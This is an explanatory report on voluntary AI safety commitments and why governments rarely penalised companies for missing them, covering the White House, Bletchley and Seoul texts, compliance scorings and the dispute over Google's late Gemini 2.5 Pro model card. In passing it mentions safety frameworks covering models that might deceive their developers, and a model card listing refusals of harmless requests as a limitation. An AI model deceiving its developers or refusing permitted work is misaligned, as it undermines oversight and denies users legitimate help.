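# Why governments that brokered voluntary AI commitments rarely sanctioned shortfalls

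## The promises and the governments that brokered them

Voluntary AI commitments are public promises about safety that AI developers make at a government's request, without a legal obligation. The main ones date from 2023 and 2024. The White House under President Joe Biden obtained eight promises from 16 companies, in three rounds. The United Kingdom brokered an understanding on safety testing at a summit in November 2023 and then, together with South Korea, obtained further commitments in May 2024. Companies later fulfilled some of these promises late or only in part, and did not fulfill others, but the governments that brokered them seldom visibly penalized the companies. An explanation has to start with the texts of the commitments, because the companies promised less in writing than ministers announced, particularly on government testing.

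Most of the promises concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI systems about as capable as the best then in existence, or more so.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the first version of the White House commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the eight promises under safety, security and trust.

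Two of the promises concern safety before release. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. They promised to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias. They also promised to share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards.

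On security, the companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The companies would give access only to employees who needed it for their jobs, and would offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported flaws.

The other four promises come under the heading of trust. The companies promised to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, support research on risks to society, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer. An outsider can check the reporting promise more easily than most of the others. For each significant new release within the scope of the commitments, a company promised to publish its safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, the model's effects on fairness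 and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Developers usually do this in a model card, a document published with a model that describes its capabilities, limits and safety tests. The commitments set no deadline for publishing the report after a release.

The companies promised "external" testing by independent experts and named no public agency. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* reported that companies did not need approval from any specific outside group before a release, and that they had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them. A company could therefore keep all eight promises without giving a government official access to an unreleased model.

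Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in a second round on 12 September 2023. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same eight headings as the July text but covers different models. In July, the model-specific promises applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September, they applied to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a company could therefore release its strongest model yet without having to report on it, as long as a competitor's was stronger. The September text was weaker in some places, though. For example, companies had to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple became the 16th signatory on 26 July 2024, according to the White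 House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

Both versions contain a clause saying that the companies intend to keep the promises until regulation covers "substantially the same issues". The clause does not tie the promises to Biden's presidency, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody undid them when his executive order on AI was rescinded. The clause also does not specify whether federal, state or foreign regulations would count.

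The administration presented the commitments as provisional. In July it called them only a first step towards binding obligations, and in September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". The White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said that officials would "use every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, and that legislation was needed as well. The NPR reporter who interviewed him could find no exact outline of how the White House would hold a company to account (Michigan Public, *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, 2023).

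### The testing agreement at Bletchley Park

Government testing became part of the discussion in Britain, which hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 governments, including China's, signed a general declaration about the risks of AI. A smaller session on the second day dealt with testing. Ten countries and the European Union took part, but China did not. The companies taking part were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

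The meeting produced a chair's statement, which is the host's summary and not a contract between the participants. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), those present "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models. Governments acknowledged an "increasing role" in ensuring that evaluators outside the company test frontier models before and after deployment. Developers acknowledged a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests. No company undertook in the statement to open its models to a particular body by a particular time.

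Ministers described a firmer arrangement. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before their release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had. In the accompanying press release, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he said that the world should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework". A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers went further. They reported that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and welcomed company commitments to work with Britain's new testing institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing".

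Companies may well have given such assurances in person or by letter, but the chair's statement does not include them. The two company leaders quoted in the press release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, welcomed the new institute without promising it any access. In the same press release, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

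Pre-deployment access means letting a government body test a model before the developer releases it. Britain's testing body is AISI, which the government launched at the Bletchley summit as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff put large batches of automated questions to a model, have specialists probe it for dangerous behaviour, and run trials to measure whether novices get further with a harmful task when the model helps them. AISI has no power to compel developers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, would not be responsible for release decisions, and would receive information on a voluntary basis. AISI sat in the science and technology ministry until July 2026, when the government announced the department's abolition and,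 according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office.

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its name has since changed again, and it appears in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

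The U.S. AI Safety Institute did get a written promise of access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum that set out how the institute would receive their major new models before and after public release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST described the testing as building on the White House commitments, but the access came from these separate documents, which applied only to the two companies that signed them. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that such memorandums have no legal force.

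### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, six months after Bletchley, the British and South Korean governments opened a second summit by announcing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had accepted. Four more had joined by February 2025, according to MLex (2025). The signatories only partly overlap with those of the White House commitments.

| Commitments signed | Companies |
|---|---|
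| White House and Seoul | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; Nvidia (Seoul from February 2025) |
| White House only | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Seoul only | G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu; 01.AI, Magic and MiniMax (from February 2025) |

The Seoul text is more specific than either of its predecessors and sets a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Some companies had been writing such documents of their own accord since September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit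 that evaluates frontier models.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full, sets out a procedure in which the company makes the judgement at each step. The company first assesses a model's risks across its life, including before deployment. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It then checks how close its models come to those thresholds. It also states in advance what it will do if a model reaches one, and it may continue developing and deploying that model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

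The procedure mostly qualifies the role of governments with the words "as appropriate". Companies should, as appropriate, consider the results of outside evaluations, including any by their home governments, and take advice on thresholds from trusted parties, including those governments. The text defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft that is the United States, so the British hosts, who had by then built a testing institute, gained no particular claim on the developers they most wanted to test.

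Two paragraphs deal with openness. Companies must be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share what they withhold with trusted parties such as their home governments. They must also explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" mean that companies must disclose whether governments are involved but need not involve them, so a company that gives governments no access to its models can comply by saying so.

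The signatories also affirmed a list of existing best practices that repeats the eight White House headings almost word for word. The list includes public reporting on capabilities and limitations, so companies that had never signed the White House commitments, such as xAI and Mistral, accepted a version of the promise behind model cards.

Neither the UK nor South Korea, the two hosts, described the commitments as a substitute for law. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes Sunak on the "transparency and accountability" the companies would provide, and South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, on the safety measures his government expected of them. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist whom the UK had chosen to lead an international report on AI safety, said that other regulatory measures would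 "obviously" have to accompany the commitments.

### What a government can do about a missed promise

A shortfall is a promised action that was late, incomplete or never taken. A breach is a shortfall that contradicts the wording of the commitment. The Seoul text gives a date for safety frameworks, so a signatory with no framework on that date is in breach. A model card published a month after its model is also a shortfall, but it is much harder to call a breach because the White House text sets no deadline.

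A government that notices a shortfall can respond in several ways. The mildest is to complain privately to the company, by phone or letter. The government can also criticise the company publicly by name, not invite it to the next summit or, where public purchasing rules allow, pass it over for contracts. More serious responses are a formal investigation and a penalty such as a fine. All of these except the private complaint are sanctions, meaning disadvantages that a government deliberately imposes because of a shortfall. A new law differs from a sanction because it replaces the promise with a duty for every company it covers, including those that kept their word.

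An investigation or a fine needs a legal power, meaning a statute, contract or order that lets a government demand an action or punish a failure to take it. The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception, but AISI has no such power. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that legislation takes time and expected the commitments to provide "some measure of accountability" in the meantime. A minister needs no legal power to criticise a company in a speech or leave its chief executive off a guest list.

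Only some of these responses become public. Officials who found a document missing may have telephoned the company and received it, or accepted its reason for not providing it, without any public record. The arrangements also favour confidentiality. Under the Seoul text, companies share with governments what they withhold from the public, and the AI Security Institute says it cannot publish all of its test results because they often contain sensitive material. The lack of public criticism therefore does not show whether governments complained in private.

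## Unclear wording and the lack of a monitor

Perhaps governments rarely punished shortfalls because they could not show that any company had broken its word. The commitments were vaguely worded, and no office was responsible for checking compliance. This explanation fits late or thin model cards fairly well, since a company could usually argue that the wording allowed them, but it fits poorly with the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by a fixed date. Anyone could check whether companies had kept that promise, and several had not.

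### Which models the promises covered

An official who wanted to complain about a missing model card first had to show that the model needed one. The July 2023 White House text covers only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", but it gives no way to measure power, and a new model can easily beat its rivals at programming and lose to them at other tasks.

Suppose a single score measured a model's power. GPT-4 scores 100 in July 2023. By the end of 2024, the best model on the market scores 150, and a company whose own best model scores 120 releases one that scores 135. Whether the company owes the public a report depends on which text it signed and how one reads it.

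| Text | Score to compare with | Does it cover the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, if "current" means the day of release | 150, the best model on the market | No |
| July 2023, if "current" means July 2023 | 100, GPT-4 | Yes |
| September 2023 | 120, the company's own best | Yes |
| Seoul | 150, which the model must match or exceed | No |

The July text can reasonably be read as setting either a fixed line or a moving one. Its list of 2023 models suggests a fixed line, but a line fixed in 2023 would soon have covered almost every new model from a leading developer, which is an odd way to define a frontier. If the line moves, the promise covers only a model that takes the overall lead. Cohere, which signed in September, would therefore have to report on the 135-point model, while Meta, which signed in July, could argue that it did not have to. The Seoul text is slightly broader than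 the July text read with a moving line, because it also covers a model that only matches the leader.

Even when a model was clearly within scope, the commitments left room for argument. Companies promised reports only on "significant" releases, and they could leave out results of dangerous-capability tests if they thought publishing them would be irresponsible. A government that wanted to call Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a breach would have had to settle these points first, and even then the text set no deadline for reports.

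### Judgements left to the companies

The Seoul text, in AGORA's copy, uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times. Companies must assess a model's risks before deploying it, but before and during training they need to do so only "as appropriate". The other three uses qualify the role of home governments and other outsiders. The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the company does. An official who thought a company should have tested a model halfway through training could tell it so, but could not point to any wording the company had violated. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses the question that the phrase leaves open.

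The exception for sensitive information is even harder to police, because the company itself weighs the harm of publishing against the public benefit. Outsiders cannot tell whether it weighed them fairly without seeing what it withheld, and the phrase "as appropriate" again qualifies its duty to show that material to its home government.

The September version of the White House commitments has a similar weakness. Companies would test their models and share information in a manner consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", according to the White House. Companies write their own contracts, so a company could cite a confidentiality clause with a business partner as a reason not to share. Some of the wording is also vague. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information, and committed "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy.

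The most consequential judgement in the Seoul text concerns the thresholds, because each company sets its own. The drafters saw the danger and wrote that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Most of the published frameworks do not make this easy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores were low, and the paper found many of the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word. Because the Seoul text refers the reader to the company's framework, a government checking for a breach would often have found no clear answer there.

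### How 16 companies scored on the White House commitments

The fullest attempt to check the White House commitments came in August 2025 from Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the text's own wording, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They scored all 16 signatories on each indicator, producing 480 scores. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, which excluded press reports and leaks. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship.

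The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better.

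Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (Those figures count Palantir among the zeros, but the paper's table of scores lists it with full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.) Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, both through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

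A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke a promise. Only the sixth of the eight commitments is a promise to report publicly, though the first adds that companies will describe their testing procedures in the same reports. A company that guarded its weights perfectly but never wrote about it would score zero on security without having broken its commitment. It might have good reason not to publish, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

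High scores need the same caution. The 92% average for marking AI-generated audio and images partly reflects points given automatically to companies that make no such models. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Of all the commitments, the sixth is the one where a score of zero comes closest to showing a shortfall. Its text expressly requires companies to report safety evaluations, but only five of the 16 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for doing so. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. An official would at least have had grounds for writing to the other 11 about safety evaluations. But the study scored each company's flagship model whether or not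 it was more powerful than the industry frontier, so a July signatory whose flagship trailed a competitor's could have replied that it owed no report.

The scoring also shows how unclear the wording was. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 items and disagreed on 117, about one in four. They attributed much of this to ambiguity in the commitments and in how they applied to each company. If two people looking for the same thing in the same documents differ that often, a company's lawyers could easily have contested an official accusation.

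### No office had the job of checking

Governments could have dealt with much of this by asking the companies. Wang and colleagues identify the lack of any mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public as a key design flaw of the White House commitments. The White House had said that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but the commitments gave no agency the task of collecting evidence and did not require companies to submit any. A year after the first signing, a journalist, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review*, asked the seven original companies what they had done under each heading, and six replied.

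The Seoul commitments have the same gap. Under their accountability section, companies agreed to set up internal governance and assign responsibilities, but the section creates no outside body they must answer to. In its press release, the UK government announced that each company would publish a framework but did not say who would read the frameworks or keep a list. The government's web page for the commitments records one update after publication, which added new signatories on 7 February 2025. The page does not show which existing signatories had delivered.

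With no monitor in place, companies published their own accounts of their progress. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) listed the company's progress on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. Anthropic keeps a web page that matches each of its commitments to the steps it has taken, which Wang and colleagues recommend as a model for others. Such accounts are useful, but companies tend to judge themselves generously. Meta counted its public documentation as sharing information with governments and other companies, and Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered AI systems. The researchers accepted neither claim. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside checks on whether developers follow their safety frameworks were still limited, partly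 for lack of standardised external audits.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. Each promise should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. Promises should fit the company, or at least its role in the industry, so that a firm that builds no models does not promise to protect model weights. Companies should have to report publicly on what they have done, for example six months after signing, and distinguish what they changed from what they would have done anyway.

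The governments concerned could have done any of this. The researchers point out that the Biden White House adopted some of these ideas in 2024, when it obtained voluntary commitments against sexual images made or shared without consent. Those commitments gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to reflect their different platforms. So the vagueness of the 2023 text and the absence of a monitor were to some extent choices. Yet President Biden had called the 2023 promises "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

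### The Seoul promises that anyone could check

Checking whether companies had kept their promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 required no indicators or inside information, and nonprofits with no official powers did it within days. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

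The figure of ten includes some debatable cases, such as Meta, which had published a framework that the group found incomplete, and xAI, whose document was a draft. The Seoul text does not say whether a draft counts as a framework, but there is no such ambiguity when a company has published nothing. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the then 20 signatories had still published no framework, including the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined only days before the summit, so missing the deadline itself was excusable, but Zhipu had been a signatory from the start.

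The most recent scoring is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which this nonprofit published in July 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Adherence to the Seoul commitments is one of 37 indicators, and it feeds into a broader grade for information sharing. There is also a separate grade for safety frameworks. The seven Seoul signatories in the index received these:

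| Company | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | D- | D |
| Mistral | F | D- |

These grades measure the quality of a company's practices, not whether it kept its promise. Alibaba Cloud, which never signed at Seoul, received the same two grades as Zhipu, which did. The comments, made some 16 months after the deadline, are plainer evidence. In them, the Future of Life Institute notes that Zhipu has no published framework, and its first recommendation to Mistral is to publish a full one.

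The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger line, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds, with no exception based on competitors' actions. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company was required to stop.

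The Seoul commitments allowed companies to change their approach if they explained the changes and their reasons in public updates. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks with what the companies said about each revision. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Where a company had published an account of the revision, readers could not identify 64% of the significant changes from it, or 30% if a general mention of the type of commitment is enough. For example, OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not include this change among the 12 it listed.

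The percentages are somewhat uncertain, since language models did much of the coding and the author, who had also designed the method, settled the disputed cases. A silent change is also not necessarily a breach, because the Seoul text requires an explanation but not a complete list. A company that described its revision in general terms could say that it had complied. But Zhu found no published account of any kind for xAI's four revisions between February 2025 and June 2026, which made 88 significant changes in total. That is very hard to reconcile with a promise to give reasons publicly.

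So governments could have pointed to breaches, or to something very close to them. Unclear wording can explain why nobody penalised a company for a late model card or for silence about its security, since an accusation might well have failed, but not why governments said so little about companies that had published no framework at all. It is also a better excuse for not imposing a fine than for not speaking, because a minister can publicly ask a company where its framework is without first proving a breach.

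Governments may have let the clear breaches pass partly because those breaches seemed unimportant. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had all published frameworks, and a government might see little point in denouncing Mistral or Zhipu when the developers it worried about most had complied, at least on paper. This would mean that governments could identify a breach and let it pass for reasons other than unclear wording or the lack of a monitor.

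## What the British and South Korean hosts did about late documents

In March 2025, Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The model came from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. MPs submitted three written questions about what ministers were doing about the Seoul commitments, and two of the questions named Google. The minister had to respond, but did not say whether the company had fallen short. South Korea, the other host, appears to have said nothing in public about whether any signatory had complied.

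### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released the model on 25 March without a model card, calling it experimental and saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days, *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, compared the omission with the White House and Seoul commitments and pointed out that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

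Google then opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the card was missing because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch. Doshi also described the release as a limited one to collect feedback, which seems inconsistent with giving free access to so many people.

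Google said less about government testing. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google DeepMind told Fortune it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The company did not say whether AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model, although it had given AISI earlier Gemini models.

Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Most of the figures in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compare the model with competitors at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The safety section has five figures from automated tests, each showing the change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's safety policies in text fell by 3.6 percentage points. Without the absolute rates, a reader cannot tell how often either model breaks the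 rules. Google said it had run dangerous-capability tests under its own safety framework, but it gave no results and promised a report on such tests soon. The main safety limitations it reported were that the model refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy". Google named no outside tester or government body in the card.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) that either Google had not finished its safety tests when it released the model, or it had finished them and was now holding back results until a model reached all users. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment, a promise Google may have broken if the tests were unfinished, but not if it only published the results late. Google told Fortune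 that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. According to TIME, it reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas that included hacking. Until then, the public could use the model, but Google had published no results about its improved hacking ability. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a further update on 27 June.

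Other developers were late too. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. Google could hardly have made the same argument, because it had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its rivals. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still published nothing on its safety at the end of August.

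### The parliamentarians' letter and the Seoul text

On 29 August 2025 the activist group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. Sixty UK parliamentarians had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 names: 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords, and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Joseph Miller, the group's director, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies' apparent violations, but had focused on Google because DeepMind was close by.

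The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to name each model's outside and government testers, with dates. Their complaints rest on different passages of the Seoul text, and some complaints are much stronger than others.

| Complaint | What the Seoul text requires | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| No safety report on the day of release | Public reporting and transparency, with no deadline | A shortfall, but hard to call a breach |
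| A first card with little detail | Transparency, except where disclosure would add to risk or reveal sensitive commercial information | A shortfall; Google could invoke the exceptions |
| No sign of outside testing before release | A risk assessment before deployment; outside results "as appropriate" | No breach shown |
| Silence on whether governments had tested the model | An explanation of "how, if at all," governments take part | The closest to a breach |

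News reports made the promise sound firmer than it was. TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) both said that companies had promised to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments. In the text that AGORA reproduces, those two words apply only to a model's capabilities, its limitations, and its appropriate and inappropriate uses. Risk assessments come under paragraph VII, which has the exceptions for sensitive information. (Both articles also date the summit to February 2024 instead of May.) Google's first card covered capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, but not inappropriate uses.

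Google said it had assessed the risks itself before the release. Bankston suspected otherwise because of the card's timing and lack of detail. The letter quotes the passage about independent evaluators, including the qualifier "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to Google.

The dispute over the word "experimental" arises because the Seoul text never defines deployment. Google could say that an experimental version comes before deployment, while the letter says the label does not absolve the company of its obligations. In ordinary usage the letter is surely right. The definition matters more for tests by outsiders than for Google's own, which the company said it had run before 25 March anyway. If deployment meant the later production launch, a government body could receive a model already in public use and still count as testing it "before deployment".

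Google's silence about the role of governments is harder to defend, because the promise in paragraph VIII to explain that role has no exception for commercial secrets. Google did not answer Fortune's question in April. Its first card named no outside testers, and its longer document did not disclose whether AISI was among them. Google could argue that paragraph VIII asks for a general description of its process rather than a list of testers for each model, and that this paragraph has no deadline either. That argument would be more convincing if Google had pointed to such a description when Fortune asked.

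### Google's account of the testing

Google DeepMind answered the letter by telling both magazines that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" as part of their development, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the release on 25 March. Most people who read that AISI checks Google's models during development would assume that the checks come before public release. Both statements can be literally true if development continued through the experimental and preview versions. But AISI would then have become involved only after the public had the model, which is not the pre-deployment testing that British ministers had announced after Bletchley.

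The company named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME did not report when they received the model or mention any American agency, so even in August the public did not know whether Google's home government had tested it. Google supplied part of the explanation that paragraph VIII calls for by naming AISI, but it did so five months after the release and in reply to a journalist.

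AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the British government could find out from its own staff, without waiting for Google, whether and when the institute had received the model.

### The minister's answers

A written question of 24 June 2025 asked whether the technology secretary would discuss with Google its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in the department, replied on 2 July. "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements," Clark wrote, according to *Google* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Clark added that AISI was still discussing with all major developers, including Google DeepMind, how they were implementing their safety frameworks. The government also welcomed a framework that Google had "recently published" and the company's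 plans to publish safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The next question was specifically about Gemini 2.5 Pro and what assessment the secretary of state had made of Google's compliance. Clark's reply of 7 July, also on Parallel Parliament, repeats the earlier answer word for word, including a typo ("discussions will all major developers").

Neither reply contains an assessment or shows whether the department made one. They also don't mention Gemini 2.5 Pro or its late model card. The first question asked about talks on compliance, but Clark answered by citing talks between AISI and the companies about implementing frameworks, a related but different subject. The replies leave out whether AISI had tested the model, a point on which Google had been silent since April. AISI may have promised Google confidentiality, but a minister could have told Parliament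 about such a promise.

The praise for Google's framework did not address the complaint either, which was about a model card. Clark did not identify the framework, but it was probably the version METR had described in March 2025, which covers models that might deceive their developers. If so, Google had published it before most of the dispute, and it had no bearing on whether the company reported its test results on time. That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded that Google DeepMind had published its framework but that it was unclear how far the company had put it into practice.

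The minister had some reason to avoid criticizing Google's delay publicly. By July the company had largely filled the gap by publishing its longer documents, and the commitments set no deadline. The government may also have thought AISI's private talks more useful than a reprimand. Neither point explains why Clark could not say whether a government institute had tested the model.

The department had been similarly unspecific from the start. When the hosts announced the Seoul commitments in May 2024, Computer Weekly asked it whether voluntary promises were enough, given reports that developers had not yet given AISI the early access they had agreed to. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). It went further in January 2025, when a written answer described plans to build on the Seoul and Bletchley commitments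 with binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful models (UK Parliament, 2025). Clark's answers six months later do not mention those plans.

### After the August letter

The parliamentarians addressed their letter to Hassabis and asked nothing of the government, so ministers had no formal reason to reply. A non-exhaustive search of written parliamentary answers found no reply from any minister. Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI in the department on 7 September, nine days after the letter, according to UK Parliament.

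The closest thing to a response came on 28 October, when Narayan answered a question about how mandatory pre-deployment testing would affect risks to the public. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister wrote that AISI evaluates models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", and that it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. That may fairly describe AISI's usual practice, but two months earlier Google had told TIME that the institute received one of the year's leading models only after its public release.

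MPs were still pressing the general point a year later. In a letter of 4 September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked Narayan whether the government thought companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. A security incident involving OpenAI's agents, rather than a late document, prompted her question.

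### The deadline for safety frameworks

The promise to publish a safety framework did have a deadline, the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project's finding that ten of the 16 original signatories had not fully met the commitments reached an official publication, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications. METR, which keeps its own list, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in December 2025, still had the same twelve companies. These were the other eight signatories:

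| Signatory | Signed | What it had published by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | May 2024 | No framework |
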